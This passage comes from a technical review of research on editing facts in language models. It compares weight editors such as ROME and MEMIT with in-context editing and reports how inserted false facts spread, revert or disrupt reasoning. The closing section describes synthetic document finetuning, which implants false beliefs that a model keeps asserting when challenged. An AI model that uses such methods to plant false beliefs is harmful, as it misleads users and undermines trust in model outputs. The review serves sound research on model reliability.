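| Unedited | 83 → 63 | 82 → 62 | 84 → 65 |
| Edited with ROME | 79 → 33 | 79 → 30 | 80 → 33 |
| Edited with MEMIT | 82 → 40 | 83 → 31 | 82 → 39 |

In the original study, the statement alone lowered the unedited model's score by 20 points, and a ROME edit without the statement lowered it by 4. Together they lowered it by 50 points, about twice the sum of the separate losses. For MEMIT, the separate losses were 20 points and 1 point, and the joint loss was 43. The three studies agree closely, but they all draw on CounterFact, so they are not fully independent.

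A 20-point drop in this score does not mean that accuracy fell by 20 points. The score compares only two answers, and one of them appears in the prompt, so contextual entrainment would make it more likely in any case. In the unedited GPT-J that Zhang and colleagues tested, the statement raised the average probability of the false answer from 0.31% to 4.60%. It also raised the average probability of the correct answer, from 9.43% to 17.08%, much as the sentence about Paris helped "Berlin". The score still fell because the false answer became more likely than the correct one on many individual questions.

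The edit and the statement could produce the large joint loss without amplifying each other. A model fails a question only when the new answer becomes more probable than the original, so two effects that are each too weak to cause a failure can cause one together. In the same experiment, the statement multiplied the odds of the new answer by about 16, and the ROME edit multiplied them by about 8. As a rough check, applying both factors gives the new answer a probability of about 29%, and the measured figure was 26%. For MEMIT, the same calculation gives 13%, against a measured 18%. These are averages over thousands of questions, so the match is only suggestive.

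The 4-point loss doesn't show that the edits are harmless, because it mostly measures the model when the edit hasn't been triggered. ROME acts when the model processes the subject's name, which an ordinary neighbor question does not contain. In a real conversation about Darrieux, the prompt would contain her name and trigger the edit.

How much of the harm comes from the statement rather than the edit depends on the model. With the statement in front, the unedited GPT-2-medium fell from 75% to 46%, so it preferred the false answer more often than not. The unedited Llama-2-7B fell from 83% to 58%, and its score with the statement was 47% after a ROME edit and 25% after a MEMIT edit. In Llama-2-7B, the statement alone raised the false answer's average probability to 16.4%, and adding the ROME edit raised it to 22.8%.

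### Too much attention to the edited subject

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-J. In one of their examples, an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, and the model then tends to place the Pyramids there too. After the edit, some attention heads had shifted their attention toward the edited subject. The false answer was more likely when the shift toward the last token of the subject's name was larger, with a correlation of 0.55 on questions that followed the edit statement.

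They then ran the edited model with the unedited model's attention proportions in ten consecutive layers. This cut the probability of the false answer by more than half, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation. During editing, their remedy penalizes attention heads that drift too far toward the subject. It improved scores substantially in five models and lowered edit success by only 0.19%.

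*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that this excess attention is how ROME and MEMIT work, rather than a side effect. If so, an editor could not remove it completely without undoing the edit. But the penalty does little harm, which suggests that edits need less of the extra attention than these editors produce.

### Showing the model which questions to leave alone

In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt every time, so the CounterFact+ problem arises on every question. IKE, a method that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, is meant to solve it with worked examples called demonstrations. Each contains a line labeled "New Fact", then a prompt and the answer the model should give. There are three types, illustrated here with the false new fact that the composer Sylvano Bussotti plays jazz instead of opera. A copy demonstration repeats the fact word for word. An update demonstration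 rephrases it as "Sylvano Bussotti performs", again with the answer "jazz". A retain demonstration has a prompt about another musician, Fritz Kreisler, and the answer is "violin", which the new fact doesn't affect.

A full prompt has up to 32 copy, update and retain demonstrations in a 1:3:4 ratio, followed by the actual new fact and the question. A search program picks demonstrations about facts similar to the new one. The table shows the results on GPT-J. The first two columns give the share of questions for which the new answer was more likely than the original.

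| Method | Edited question | Reworded question | Neighborhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.2% | 15.9% | 83.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.9% | 96.4% | 11.9% |
| MEND | 90.4% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| ROME | 100% | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| New fact alone in the prompt | 99.7% | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| IKE | 100% | 95.2% | 77.0% |
| IKE without retain demonstrations | 100% | 99.8% | 11.5% |

MEND trains a second network to compute the change in weights. IKE protected neighboring facts far better than MEND and fine-tuning did, and about as well as ROME.

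Zheng and colleagues' claim that prompting has fewer side effects is partly right for IKE. On questions about other properties of the edited subject, IKE failed a strict test in 1.7% of cases, compared with 24.1% for ROME. IKE also did much better on a series of dated facts, such as who was US president in 2010, 2017 and 2021. After the last fact, IKE preserved 88% of the first answer's probability while ROME preserved 0.08%, though IKE had the advantage that all the facts were still in the prompt.

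But the protection comes from the demonstrations, not from leaving the weights unchanged. Stating the new fact alone lowered the neighborhood score from 83.2% to 37.9%, a worse result than MEND's. Without retain demonstrations, IKE scored 11.5%, so the other examples taught the model to give the new answer to questions about other subjects too. Picking the examples at random also lowered the score, from 77.0% to 45.0%. Even in OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, stating the fact alone lowered the score from 86.9% to 32.3%, and IKE brought it back to 85.1%.

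The paper's introduction also reports a 30-point gain in specificity for IKE over ROME. That figure comes from a different measure, the average amount by which the original answer's probability exceeds the new one's. It was 35.2 points with IKE, 5.0 with ROME and 7.4 in the unedited model. IKE therefore changed the model's behavior, making it favor the original answers much more strongly than before. Users may welcome that change, but it isn't evidence that IKE disturbs the model less than ROME does.

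A bare statement lowered the same unedited GPT-J's score by 45 points in this experiment but by only 20 in CounterFact+. The "New Fact" label may explain the difference, since it marks the statement as something to apply to whatever comes next, but the two studies also used different selections of questions.

CounterFact+ also changes the comparison with ROME. The ordinary test favors ROME because its questions never mention the edited subject, whereas a prompted model always has the statement in its prompt. When both prompts contain the statement, the unedited GPT-J scores 63% and the ROME-edited one 33%. ROME is safer for questions asked in isolation, and a plain statement does less damage in a conversation that already mentions the new fact. None of these studies compared IKE with an edited model when both prompts contained the statement.

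Later work has not removed the problem. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested Llama-3.2-3B and found neighborhood scores of 34.3% with a plain statement and 52.0% with IKE. An earlier method had trained a program to choose the demonstrations and rewarded it only when the edit succeeded. The program learned to throw out the retain demonstrations, and the score dropped to 34.7%. The 2026 method instead uses the reward:

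reward = edit succeeds − λ₁ × (reworded question fails) − λ₂ × (neighbor question fails)

Each term written in words is 1 or 0, and the two λ values set the size of the penalties. This raised the score to 57.7% and the edit success rate from 78.0% with IKE to 92.0%. The main results don't include a score for the unedited model, so they don't show how much of the remaining 42% is damage from editing. The researchers attribute the low ceiling to the limits of learning from a prompt.

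### New answers to questions they cannot answer

A prominent fact can also appear as an answer where it makes no sense. Zhang and colleagues describe a model edited to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft. When asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, it answered "Steve Jobs". They call this editing overfit and built a benchmark, EVOKE, to measure it.

EVOKE contains 1,489 false edits and several kinds of question for which the edit's new answer is always wrong. For example, one edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia, and a follow-up question asks for a famous food of the city he comes from. The right answer is now cheesesteaks, not "Philadelphia". The table shows GPT-J's results on 822 such questions, which require the model to combine the new fact with another one.

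| GPT-J | Probability of the inserted answer | Probability of the right answer | Right answer more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.27% | 5.20% | 94.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 42.5% | 8.9% | 25.6% |
| ROME | 41.0% | 18.0% | 34.9% |
| MEMIT | 25.8% | 18.5% | 50.5% |

ROME and MEMIT more than tripled the probability of the right answer, so the edited models could make some use of the new fact. But the probability of the inserted answer rose even more, and usually ended up higher than that of the right answer. The pattern also appeared in Llama-2-7B, where ROME raised the inserted answer's probability on these questions from 1.8% to 21.7%.

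The trigger for the inserted answer depends on the editing method. ROME and MEMIT tie it to the subject, so answers about other subjects barely change as long as the prompt doesn't mention the edited one. Fine-tuning also ties it to the kind of question, and raised the inserted answer's average probability from 0.31% to 56.5% on questions that asked the same thing about a different subject. In the Microsoft example, that would mean naming Steve Jobs as the founder of Amazon.

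Zhang and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the way editors train on a single pairing of question and answer. Their experiments support this explanation. Adding rewordings of the new fact to the training text made the overfitting worse, while adding other facts about the same subject reduced it. Editing many facts in one batch made little difference, perhaps because each fact still had only its own few examples.

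Their remedy uses in-context injection as the target for the edit. They give the unedited model a prompt that begins "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, and record its internal state and output probabilities. The editor then looks for a weight change that produces a similar state and similar probabilities without the prompt. With ROME, this lowered the inserted answer's probability on the two-step questions from 41.0% to 11.1%, while success on reworded questions fell only from 99.3% to 96.3%. It also raised the neighborhood score with the statement in the prompt from 33% to 50%, still below the unedited model's 65%. EVOKE doesn't report how an unedited model answers the two-step questions with the new fact in its prompt, so its results don't show whether in-context editing produces the same absurd answers less often.

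### Earlier text that brings back the old answer

Mentioning the edited subject can give a new fact too much influence, but other text can make the model revert to the old fact. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) give the example of an edit that changes Tim Cook's company from Apple to Amazon. If someone first asks who is in charge of developing the iPhone, the edited model may again place Cook at Apple.

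The CHED benchmark covers 21,782 edits. For each edit, the researchers collected words linked to the subject, the old answer and the new answer in the Wikidata database. They favored rare words, since "Magic Johnson" suggests basketball much more clearly than "English" does, and had GPT-4o mini write a short sentence using each word. A model passes if its next 50 tokens contain the new answer and not the old one.

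After 1,000 edits with MEMIT, Llama-3-8B passed 90.9% of the time with no earlier text. The rate fell to 72.7% after a sentence with a word related to the old answer, and to 46.4% after a sentence with the old answer. A sentence with the new answer raised the rate to 93.6%. Mistral-7B showed similar drops, from 86.5% to 71.0% with the related word and 50.5% with the old answer.

Some of these failures are less serious than a full return to the old answer. One edited model wrote that people in Colombia understand English, as the edit required, and then added that the official language is Spanish. The rule counts this as a failure. A prompt that contains the old answer also makes the model more likely to repeat that word somewhere in 50 tokens, whether or not it has adopted the edit. Counting only the first ten tokens raised the pass rate after a related word from 72.7% to 86.5%, so about half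 of the failures appeared only after those tokens.

The ten-token version also tested whether it matters that the sentence comes from a user. The table shows MEMIT's pass rates on Llama-3-8B.

| Sentence before the edited question | As plain text | In the user's turn of a chat |
|---|---|---|
| With a word related to the old answer | 86.5% | 73.9% |
| With a random word in its place | 88.2% | 85.2% |
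| Random sentence | 92.4% | 87.4% |

The related word did the most harm when the user said it. Park and colleagues suggest that training models to please users makes them pay more attention to what users write. After editing, the related word received more attention than any other word in the sentence in 70% of the chats, compared with 59% of the plain texts. But the chat condition also adds markers between turns, and even a random sentence lowered the pass rate by 5 points there, so only 7 or 8 points of the 12.6-point drop seem to depend on the related word. No condition puts the sentence in the assistant's turn, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the speaker from that of the chat format.

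Under the 50-token rule, IKE passed only 0.4% of the time, although the new answer was more likely than the old one in 68.8% of cases. Comparing two probabilities can thus make a method look much better than it is. But the 0.4% figure is hard to accept, because the unedited model passed 1.3% of the time and IKE hardly ever failed on direct questions in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. The setup for 1,000 edits may have prevented IKE from working as intended.

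*One Mask to Rule Them All* argues that edited models can revert because ROME and MEMIT leave the original facts in the weights, and only excess attention to the edited subject keeps them from surfacing. As evidence, it reports that a small set of switches on the weights, trained on a few edits, also restored the original answers for facts outside the training set. If so, a word like "iPhone" would draw attention away from the edit and might let the old answer return.

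Making an edit strong enough to resist words related to the old answer can increase its spread. EMMET, a weight editor related to MEMIT, still passed 90.5% of the time after such a word. But the edited Llama-3-8B answered only 14.7% of neighbor questions correctly, compared with 34.7% after MEMIT and 48.1% before any edit, and it lost most of its general ability. Park and colleagues avoided this trade-off with CoRE, a version of MEMIT that computes each edit with several different sentences in front of it and penalizes differences between the resulting internal states. Compared with MEMIT, CoRE raised the pass rate after a related word from 72.7% to 83.1% and left accuracy on neighbor questions almost unchanged, at 34.8%.

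## One strange fact, learned in training or shown in the prompt

Weight editors such as ROME insert a fact by a direct calculation, and the fact can spread to the model's answers about other subjects. Ordinary training on text can have the same effect. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models on one text at a time and checked where that text's last word turned up afterward. They also put the same texts in a prompt.

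### Teaching a model that joy is vermilion

The texts form a dataset called Outlandish, which has 110 texts for each of 12 keywords, or 1,320 in total. The keywords are three colors, three places, three jobs and three foods. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote most of the material, which ranges from plain facts to false encyclopedia entries, fantastical stories and shuffled words. The keyword comes at the end of each text. One text about hurricanes ends by linking the feeling of joy to the color vermilion. A model trained on this text continued "The color of polluted water is" with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also used "vermilion" for the color of sand and human skin.

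The researchers tested each text in a separate training run. The model was learning from other material in batches of eight examples, and the Outlandish text took one of the eight places in 20 to 40 batches in a row. The researchers then compared the keyword's probability before and after training in two ways:

priming score = average over test prompts of P_after(keyword | test prompt) / P_before(keyword | test prompt)

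memorization score = P_after(keyword | rest of the text) / P_before(keyword | rest of the text)

The test prompts share the keyword's theme, such as color, but are otherwise unrelated to the text. The invented probabilities below show how the priming score works for "vermilion".

| Test prompt | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The color of sand typically is" | 0.01% | 2% | 200 |
| "The color of polluted water is" | 0.05% | 5% | 100 |
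| "The color of human skin is" | 0.02% | 0.6% | 30 |

The priming score is (200 + 100 + 30) / 3 = 110. If the probability of "vermilion" at the end of its own text rose from 0.01% to 90%, the memorization score would be 9,000.

Even with a priming score of 110, the model in this example would still start its answer about sand with a different word 98% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore also had a model write ten tokens after each test prompt and counted how often the keyword appeared. A higher probability did lead the keyword to appear more often. In many cases, it replaced an answer that the model had given with high certainty, such as gray for sand.

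### Surprising words spread more

The researchers compared eight measurements taken before training, including the text's length and readability, to see which best predicted priming. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword where it appeared in the text. Training usually caused priming when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models.

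Dividing by a low starting probability does not explain this result, though it could inflate a score. The priming score divides by the keyword's probability after the test prompts, while the predictor is the keyword's probability at the end of the training text. All 110 texts for a keyword also share the same test prompts and starting model, so their scores have the same denominators and any differences among them must come from training.

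When a text appeared in training once every 20 batches, the link between surprise and priming was already clear after three presentations. Priming was much weaker, but still present, when the test prompts had a different theme from the text, such as jobs after a text about a color. When the model was trained on two texts with different themes at once, each caused about as much priming as a text used alone.

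One possible explanation is that a surprising text requires a bigger change to the model. Raising a keyword's probability from 0.001% to nearly 100% takes a larger change than raising it from 10%, and the extra change might affect other answers. Priming increased along with memorization during the first five training steps in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues consider the mechanism unknown.

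### The same texts in a prompt

For the prompt test, the researchers used all 1,320 texts and PaLM-2-xs, the smaller of their two PaLM-2 models. Each prompt introduced the text as a very strange story that the writer had learned was true. It then gave the text, added that "numerous strange consequences can be drawn. For instance:" and ended with a test prompt, such as the one about sand. The researchers plotted each text's priming score against the keyword's probability, as they had for training.

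With the text in the prompt, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker than in training, though still somewhat visible for a few keywords, such as "electrician". This result describes how priming varies from one text to another, so it does not establish that prompts cause less priming overall. Sun and colleagues give no average score for the prompts that would settle that question.

Some invented scores show why the two claims differ. Suppose training on surprising texts gives a priming score of 100 and training on unsurprising ones gives 2, for an average of 51 if there are equally many of each. If the same texts all scored 60 in a prompt, priming would be unrelated to surprise but higher on average than in training. If they all scored 3, priming would still be unrelated to surprise but much lower on average than in training.

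Even a random word becomes more likely once it is in the prompt, an effect called contextual entrainment. This makes a fairly high level of priming in the prompt plausible. The boost would raise the scores of surprising and unsurprising texts alike, which could itself weaken the link between surprise and priming.

*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) also found strong priming from repeated words in a prompt in all seven base models it tested. After three exposures to a word, the effect in these models ranged from 2.11 to 4.12 on the study's scale, compared with 0.61 to 1.85 in instruction-tuned models. In the tuned models, the effect tended to fade with distance from the earlier exposure. Results from a base model may therefore overstate how strongly a current assistant would repeat a keyword.

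The wording of the DeepMind prompt makes the comparison with training harder to interpret. The prompt includes a request to accept the story and draw strange consequences from it, which was absent from the training runs and arguably makes calling sand vermilion a reasonable continuation. The paper also doesn't specify whether the "before" probability for the prompt test came from the bare test prompt or from one with the same introduction but no story. If it was the bare prompt, some of the measured priming could come from the request for strange consequences.

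Putting a fact in the prompt can also help a model use it where it does apply. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave pretrained models the same information either in context or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly when the information was in context. But the tests measured valid generalization, such as reversing a stated relation, so they don't show which method more often leads models to apply a fact where it doesn't belong.

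### Two remedies for training

Sun and colleagues tested whether making the keyword less surprising would reduce priming. Their "stepping-stone" method rewrites the text so that related words lead up to the keyword. For example, a text that calls ripe bananas vermilion would first mention their usual yellow, then describe a bright red-orange color, and only then name vermilion, which is much easier to predict by that point.

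They applied the method to the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma-2b and Llama-7b, and the models still learned the original text. Ordinary rewrites and added consequences reduced priming less, so the stepping stones seem to have an effect beyond the drop that tends to occur when texts chosen for extreme scores are tested again. That effect may not come entirely from the keyword's probability, because the rewrite also adds information about what vermilion looks like and what color bananas normally are.

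The other remedy discards the largest 8% of the changes that training makes to the weights and leaves the text unchanged. This lowered the median priming score by 96% in PaLM-2, about 70% in Gemma-2b and about 50% in Llama-7b. Memorization stayed largely intact, and PaLM-2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. In the invented example, a 96% reduction would take the score from 110 to 4.4, so "vermilion" would still be over four times as likely as before training.

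The researchers found this remedy by accident. When they kept only the largest 15% of the changes, the model still memorized the text and showed priming. The smaller changes were also enough for memorization but caused much less priming. It is unknown why the largest changes cause most of the priming.

Discarding weight changes doesn't apply to prompting, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. Turning off attention heads that copy from the prompt has a similar aim, but it changes how the model processes text instead of what it learned. A user could put a stepping-stone text in a prompt, but the study did not test this. A benefit is also less likely than in training, because surprise had little to do with priming in prompts and the extra words would give the model more to copy.

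### New facts that damage old ones

Training on new facts can also make a model worse at recalling facts it already knew, even if it does not repeat the new ones. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the biographies of 2,000 of these people, leaving the other 1,000 unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about 1,000 of the known people and kept the other 1,000 known people for testing.

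The baseline model practiced only on facts it had already seen. For each of four other models, the researchers replaced one type of fact, such as birth years, with facts about unknown people. All five models then answered questions about the test people, as well as real-world questions based on Wikidata.

| New facts in fine-tuning | Birth year | Death year | Major | University | Real-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
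| None | 54.9% | 65.0% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Birth years | 25.2% | 61.8% | 51.3% | 43.0% | 17.9% |
| Death years | 52.1% | 32.2% | 51.1% | 42.6% | 16.8% |
| Majors | 53.9% | 62.7% | 24.4% | 44.5% | 16.5% |
| Universities | 52.8% | 63.5% | 50.8% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

After the model learned new facts of one type, its accuracy on other people's facts of that type fell by 50% to 60%. Accuracy fell only slightly on the other three types, for which training still included known facts. On the real-world questions, it fell by an average of about 18%. In an earlier version of the paper, Dang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar drop for facts of the same type but only 9% for real-world questions, so the size of the wider effect is uncertain.

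The researchers call these losses factual hallucinations, meaning wrong answers about facts the model had learned. The wrong answers appear with no added text in the prompt, so they are new errors stored in the model. The accuracy scores do not measure priming, because they do not show whether a wrong answer is one of the newly taught ones.

The losses were no smaller in larger models. On questions of the same type, Qwen3-8B lost 81% of its accuracy and Qwen2.5-32B lost 74%, though both had different training settings from the 1.5B model. In an experiment with real facts instead of invented people, the 1.5B model lost 37%.

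A few new facts did much more damage when they were the only examples of their type. Dang and colleagues attribute this to complete unfamiliarity. But removing the known examples also left the model with far less practice on that type of question, which may explain some of the damage.

### Attention to names and overlap between facts

Dang and colleagues traced the losses to attention. The model has to use the name in the question to recall a person's birth year, so they measured how much attention the name received when the model produced the first token of the fact. As the training included more new facts, the name received less attention and the model became less accurate.

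To test for a causal link, they trained the model with a penalty for changing the output of its attention layers. The penalty substantially reduced the accuracy losses on questions of the same type and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the names fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy improved, so less attention to names cannot be the whole explanation.

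Ending training with known facts also helped. When the last 20% of the training data was known facts and the rest was new facts, accuracy on the invented people came close to the baseline model's. Mixing the same known facts in throughout training helped less. Putting them at the end even improved accuracy on types of fact they did not include, so it seems to do more than refresh particular answers.

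The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. After the model learned new facts through one reasoning task, it lost an average of 16.6% of its accuracy on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, such as asking whether a birth year is even instead of odd. It lost only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Shared wording may also contribute to priming, since the text about joy and the question about sand both contain the word "color".

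In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) propose instead that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. They taught models facts about invented places. When the places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", the models began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the names were random identifiers, the models forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This is evidence against the ideas that the model runs out of room or that it merely learns to answer without knowing.

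Another of their experiments limits the attention explanation. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown real facts, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. Training only the feed-forward networks also left accuracy at 78%, so the damage does not require any change to the attention layers' parameters. Attention could still shift, because changing the feed-forward networks changes the attention layers' inputs. Training only the attention layers kept accuracy at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the unknown facts.

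Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the damage by saving a copy of the model after a first round of training on known facts, then penalizing later versions for departing from the copy's output probabilities. Accuracy on the other known facts fell about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary training.

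## Questions whose answers depend on the inserted fact

When a fact changes, the answers to some other questions should change too, but tests for side effects mostly count such changes as failures. If Lionel Messi leaves a team in Paris for one in Miami, he also plays in a different league and lives in a different country. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls such consequences ripple effects. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, tests whether a model changes the answers that follow from an edit and keeps the others.

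### What follows from a new sibling

The ripple effect of an edit is the set of facts that a model has to add, change or delete to stay consistent with it. RippleEdits covers facts within two steps of the edit. One false edit gives the musician Prince a sibling named Nicholas Carminowe, and six kinds of question follow from it.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
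| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
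| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Same as before |

The last row is debatable because a false edit doesn't always determine what else would be true. One of Cohen and colleagues' rules for generating questions assumes that siblings share a mother, so Carminowe's mother would also be Prince's.

The researchers did in-context editing by putting a sentence of the form "Imagine that X would have been the mother of Y" before the question. They compared this method with the weight editors ROME, MEMIT and MEND. The table shows accuracy on false facts about randomly chosen subjects, for the two models on which they ran both ROME and in-context editing.

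| Model and method | Logical generalization | Relation specificity | Average of all six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX (20B), ROME | 61.6% | 50.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B), in-context | 78.6% | 61.9% | 81.0% |
| LLaMA (7B), ROME | 54.3% | 38.9% | 48.7% |
| LLaMA (7B), in-context | 71.1% | 69.6% | 82.5% |

Over the whole benchmark, which also includes recent true facts and false ones about popular subjects, in-context editing scored higher than ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and 29 on LLaMA. The researchers ran MEMIT and MEND only on smaller models, for which there are no in-context scores to compare. On GPT-2 XL, MEND did best on logical generalization, at 39.1%, against 29.0% for MEMIT and 26.5% for ROME. But it scored only 17.0% and 13.6% on the two kinds of compositional question, where ROME and MEMIT scored between 35% and 39%.

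These scores count only edits that worked when the researchers asked about them directly, and only questions the model could answer beforehand, so each method faced a somewhat different set of questions. Because LLaMA could answer all of its counted questions beforehand, its 69.6% on relation specificity means that adding the "Imagine that" sentence made it lose about 30% of its correct answers about other properties of the same subject.

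Many of these losses were probably abstentions. In a sample of 200 failures by LLaMA across the benchmark, replies such as "unknown" made up 71% of those with in-context editing and 45% of those with ROME. ROME more often led to a wrong name or unrelated text (34.5% of failures, compared with 18% for in-context editing). The hypothetical wording may encourage a model to treat everything else about the person as uncertain, but Cohen and colleagues did not test a plainer prompt.

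### A chain of reasoning that breaks off

A supplied fact can also disrupt the steps a model takes to reach an answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a three-step question: what is the official language of the country where the First Folio's author was a citizen? A model normally goes from William Shakespeare to the Kingdom of England to English. If an edit makes the physicist Hendrik Lorentz the author, the model should instead go from Lorentz to the Netherlands to Dutch.

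In the failed chain, the model first writes that the author is Shakespeare, and the editing program replaces that with Lorentz. The model then writes "The fact is incorrect. Let's correct the answer" instead of going on to look up Lorentz's citizenship, and it never reaches a language even though the prompt contains the new fact.

Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 300 questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions with two to four steps, and measured how often editing led to wrong answers. The editing methods Mello and PokeMQA break a question into smaller ones and check each answer against a store of edited facts. EditCoT revises a written chain of reasoning. DecKER is the researchers' own method.

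| Method | Accuracy before editing | Accuracy after editing | Similarity of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 61.0% | 3.7% | 0.29 |
| Mello | 55.0% | 6.0% | 0.34 |
| PokeMQA | 69.7% | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| EditCoT | 61.0% | 25.0% | 0.61 |
| DecKER | 58.0% | 47.3% | 1.00 |

The last column compares the relations in the two chains, such as author, citizenship and language:

similarity = sum of the similarities between matching steps / number of steps in the longer chain

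An edit should change the names in a chain but not the relations, so the ideal similarity score is 1. Methods with higher similarity tended to be more accurate after editing. This only modestly supports the explanation, because a three-step chain that stops after its first step scores at most 1/3 and gives no answer, so stopping early lowers both similarity and accuracy. DecKER is guaranteed a perfect score because it uses the same plan for both conditions.

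The "before" runs for Mello and PokeMQA also used a store of facts, but it held the original facts instead of the edited ones. Supplying text therefore cannot explain the fall by itself, and the conflict between the edited facts and the model's knowledge probably matters. Unfamiliar names may matter too, because a model has to know Lorentz's citizenship to finish the edited chain and may know it less well than Shakespeare's.

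None of these methods simply states the fact before the question, which is what Cohen and colleagues did. The experiment therefore shows what can go wrong when a program corrects a model partway through its reasoning, but not that a plain statement would do as much damage.

### Planning first and inserting the fact afterwards

DecKER has the model write its plan before it sees any edited fact. For the question "What is the occupation of the spouse of the author of 'Three Sisters'?", the plan is:

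1. The author of "Three Sisters" is [person 1].
2. The spouse of [person 1] is [person 2].
3. The occupation of [person 2] is [answer].

A search program then looks for an edited fact that fits each step. It treats the top result as a match if two conditions hold:

S₁ > 1.5 and S₁ − S₂ > 0.1

S₁ and S₂ are the similarity scores of the best and second-best results. If only one condition holds, the model decides whether the edit applies. In the first step, the best result is about who wrote a different book, and S₁ is 1.28 and S₂ is 1.22. Neither condition holds, so the model fills in Anton Chekhov from memory. In the second step, S₁ is 1.80 and S₂ is 1.65. The program finds the false fact that Chekhov is married to Frederick IV and inserts "Frederick IV". Another edit makes Frederick IV a watercolorist, which gives the final answer.

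On the full set of 3,000 MQuAKE questions with false edits, DecKER scored 57.8% with Llama-3.1-8B, followed by RAE, which searches a network of linked facts, at 54.3%. EditCoT scored 36.0% and MEMIT 6.8%. On two-step questions about popular subjects from RippleEdits, DecKER scored 46.6% and the next best method 31.6%. MQuAKE scores are inflated because a method gets credit if it answers any of three wordings of a question correctly.

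DecKER did not always have a clear advantage. With Qwen2.5-7B, EditCoT scored 74.5% and DecKER 67.7% on MQuAKE questions based on real changes in the world. With GPT-4o-mini, DecKER scored 69.7% and RAE 67.0%, a difference of eight questions out of 300 that could easily be chance. Sampling six plans and choosing the most promising result raised Qwen's score on the false edits from 42.1% to 49.8%, but Llama's only from 57.8% to 59.0%. Planning first removes one source of failure, but the model still has to write a good plan and supply the facts that the edits don't.

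### Prompting, weight editing and finetuning on invented documents

The questions so far have short answers that follow from the edit in a step or two. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether models would use an inserted fact in practical tasks and keep asserting it when challenged. They inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time.

| Category | Number of facts | Example |
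|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the model's training data end | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Event after the model's training data end | 5 | The US never put its April 2025 tariff plan into effect |

Each fact came with a detailed story of a world in which it was true. The story settles some of the questions that an edit without one leaves open, such as whether a year would have a different length if gravity followed another law.

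For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts per fact, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For weight editing, they split the story into single-sentence claims and inserted them with AlphaEdit. The third method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, papers and textbook passages that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. Writing the invented documents cost about $80 per fact.

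The researchers first tested whether the models used the inserted fact in tasks that did not mention it. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, a model might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate what bakeries spend on maintenance. The prompted and finetuned models generally used the inserted facts in such tasks, although less so for egregious facts. The models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

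In one false story, a fictional researcher named Elena Marconi showed that traders are unconsciously drawn to prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, the prompted and finetuned models both recommended it and cited Marconi's research. The model edited with AlphaEdit weighed both options without mentioning her.

The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Asked about the Kansas vote, the finetuned model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit correctly answered that voters had rejected it. In a debate over several turns, another prompted model conceded that its account was "problematic"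 but did not state the true result. Prompted models often gave up the inserted fact in such debates, much as models with in-context edits did under repeated objections in HalluEditBench.

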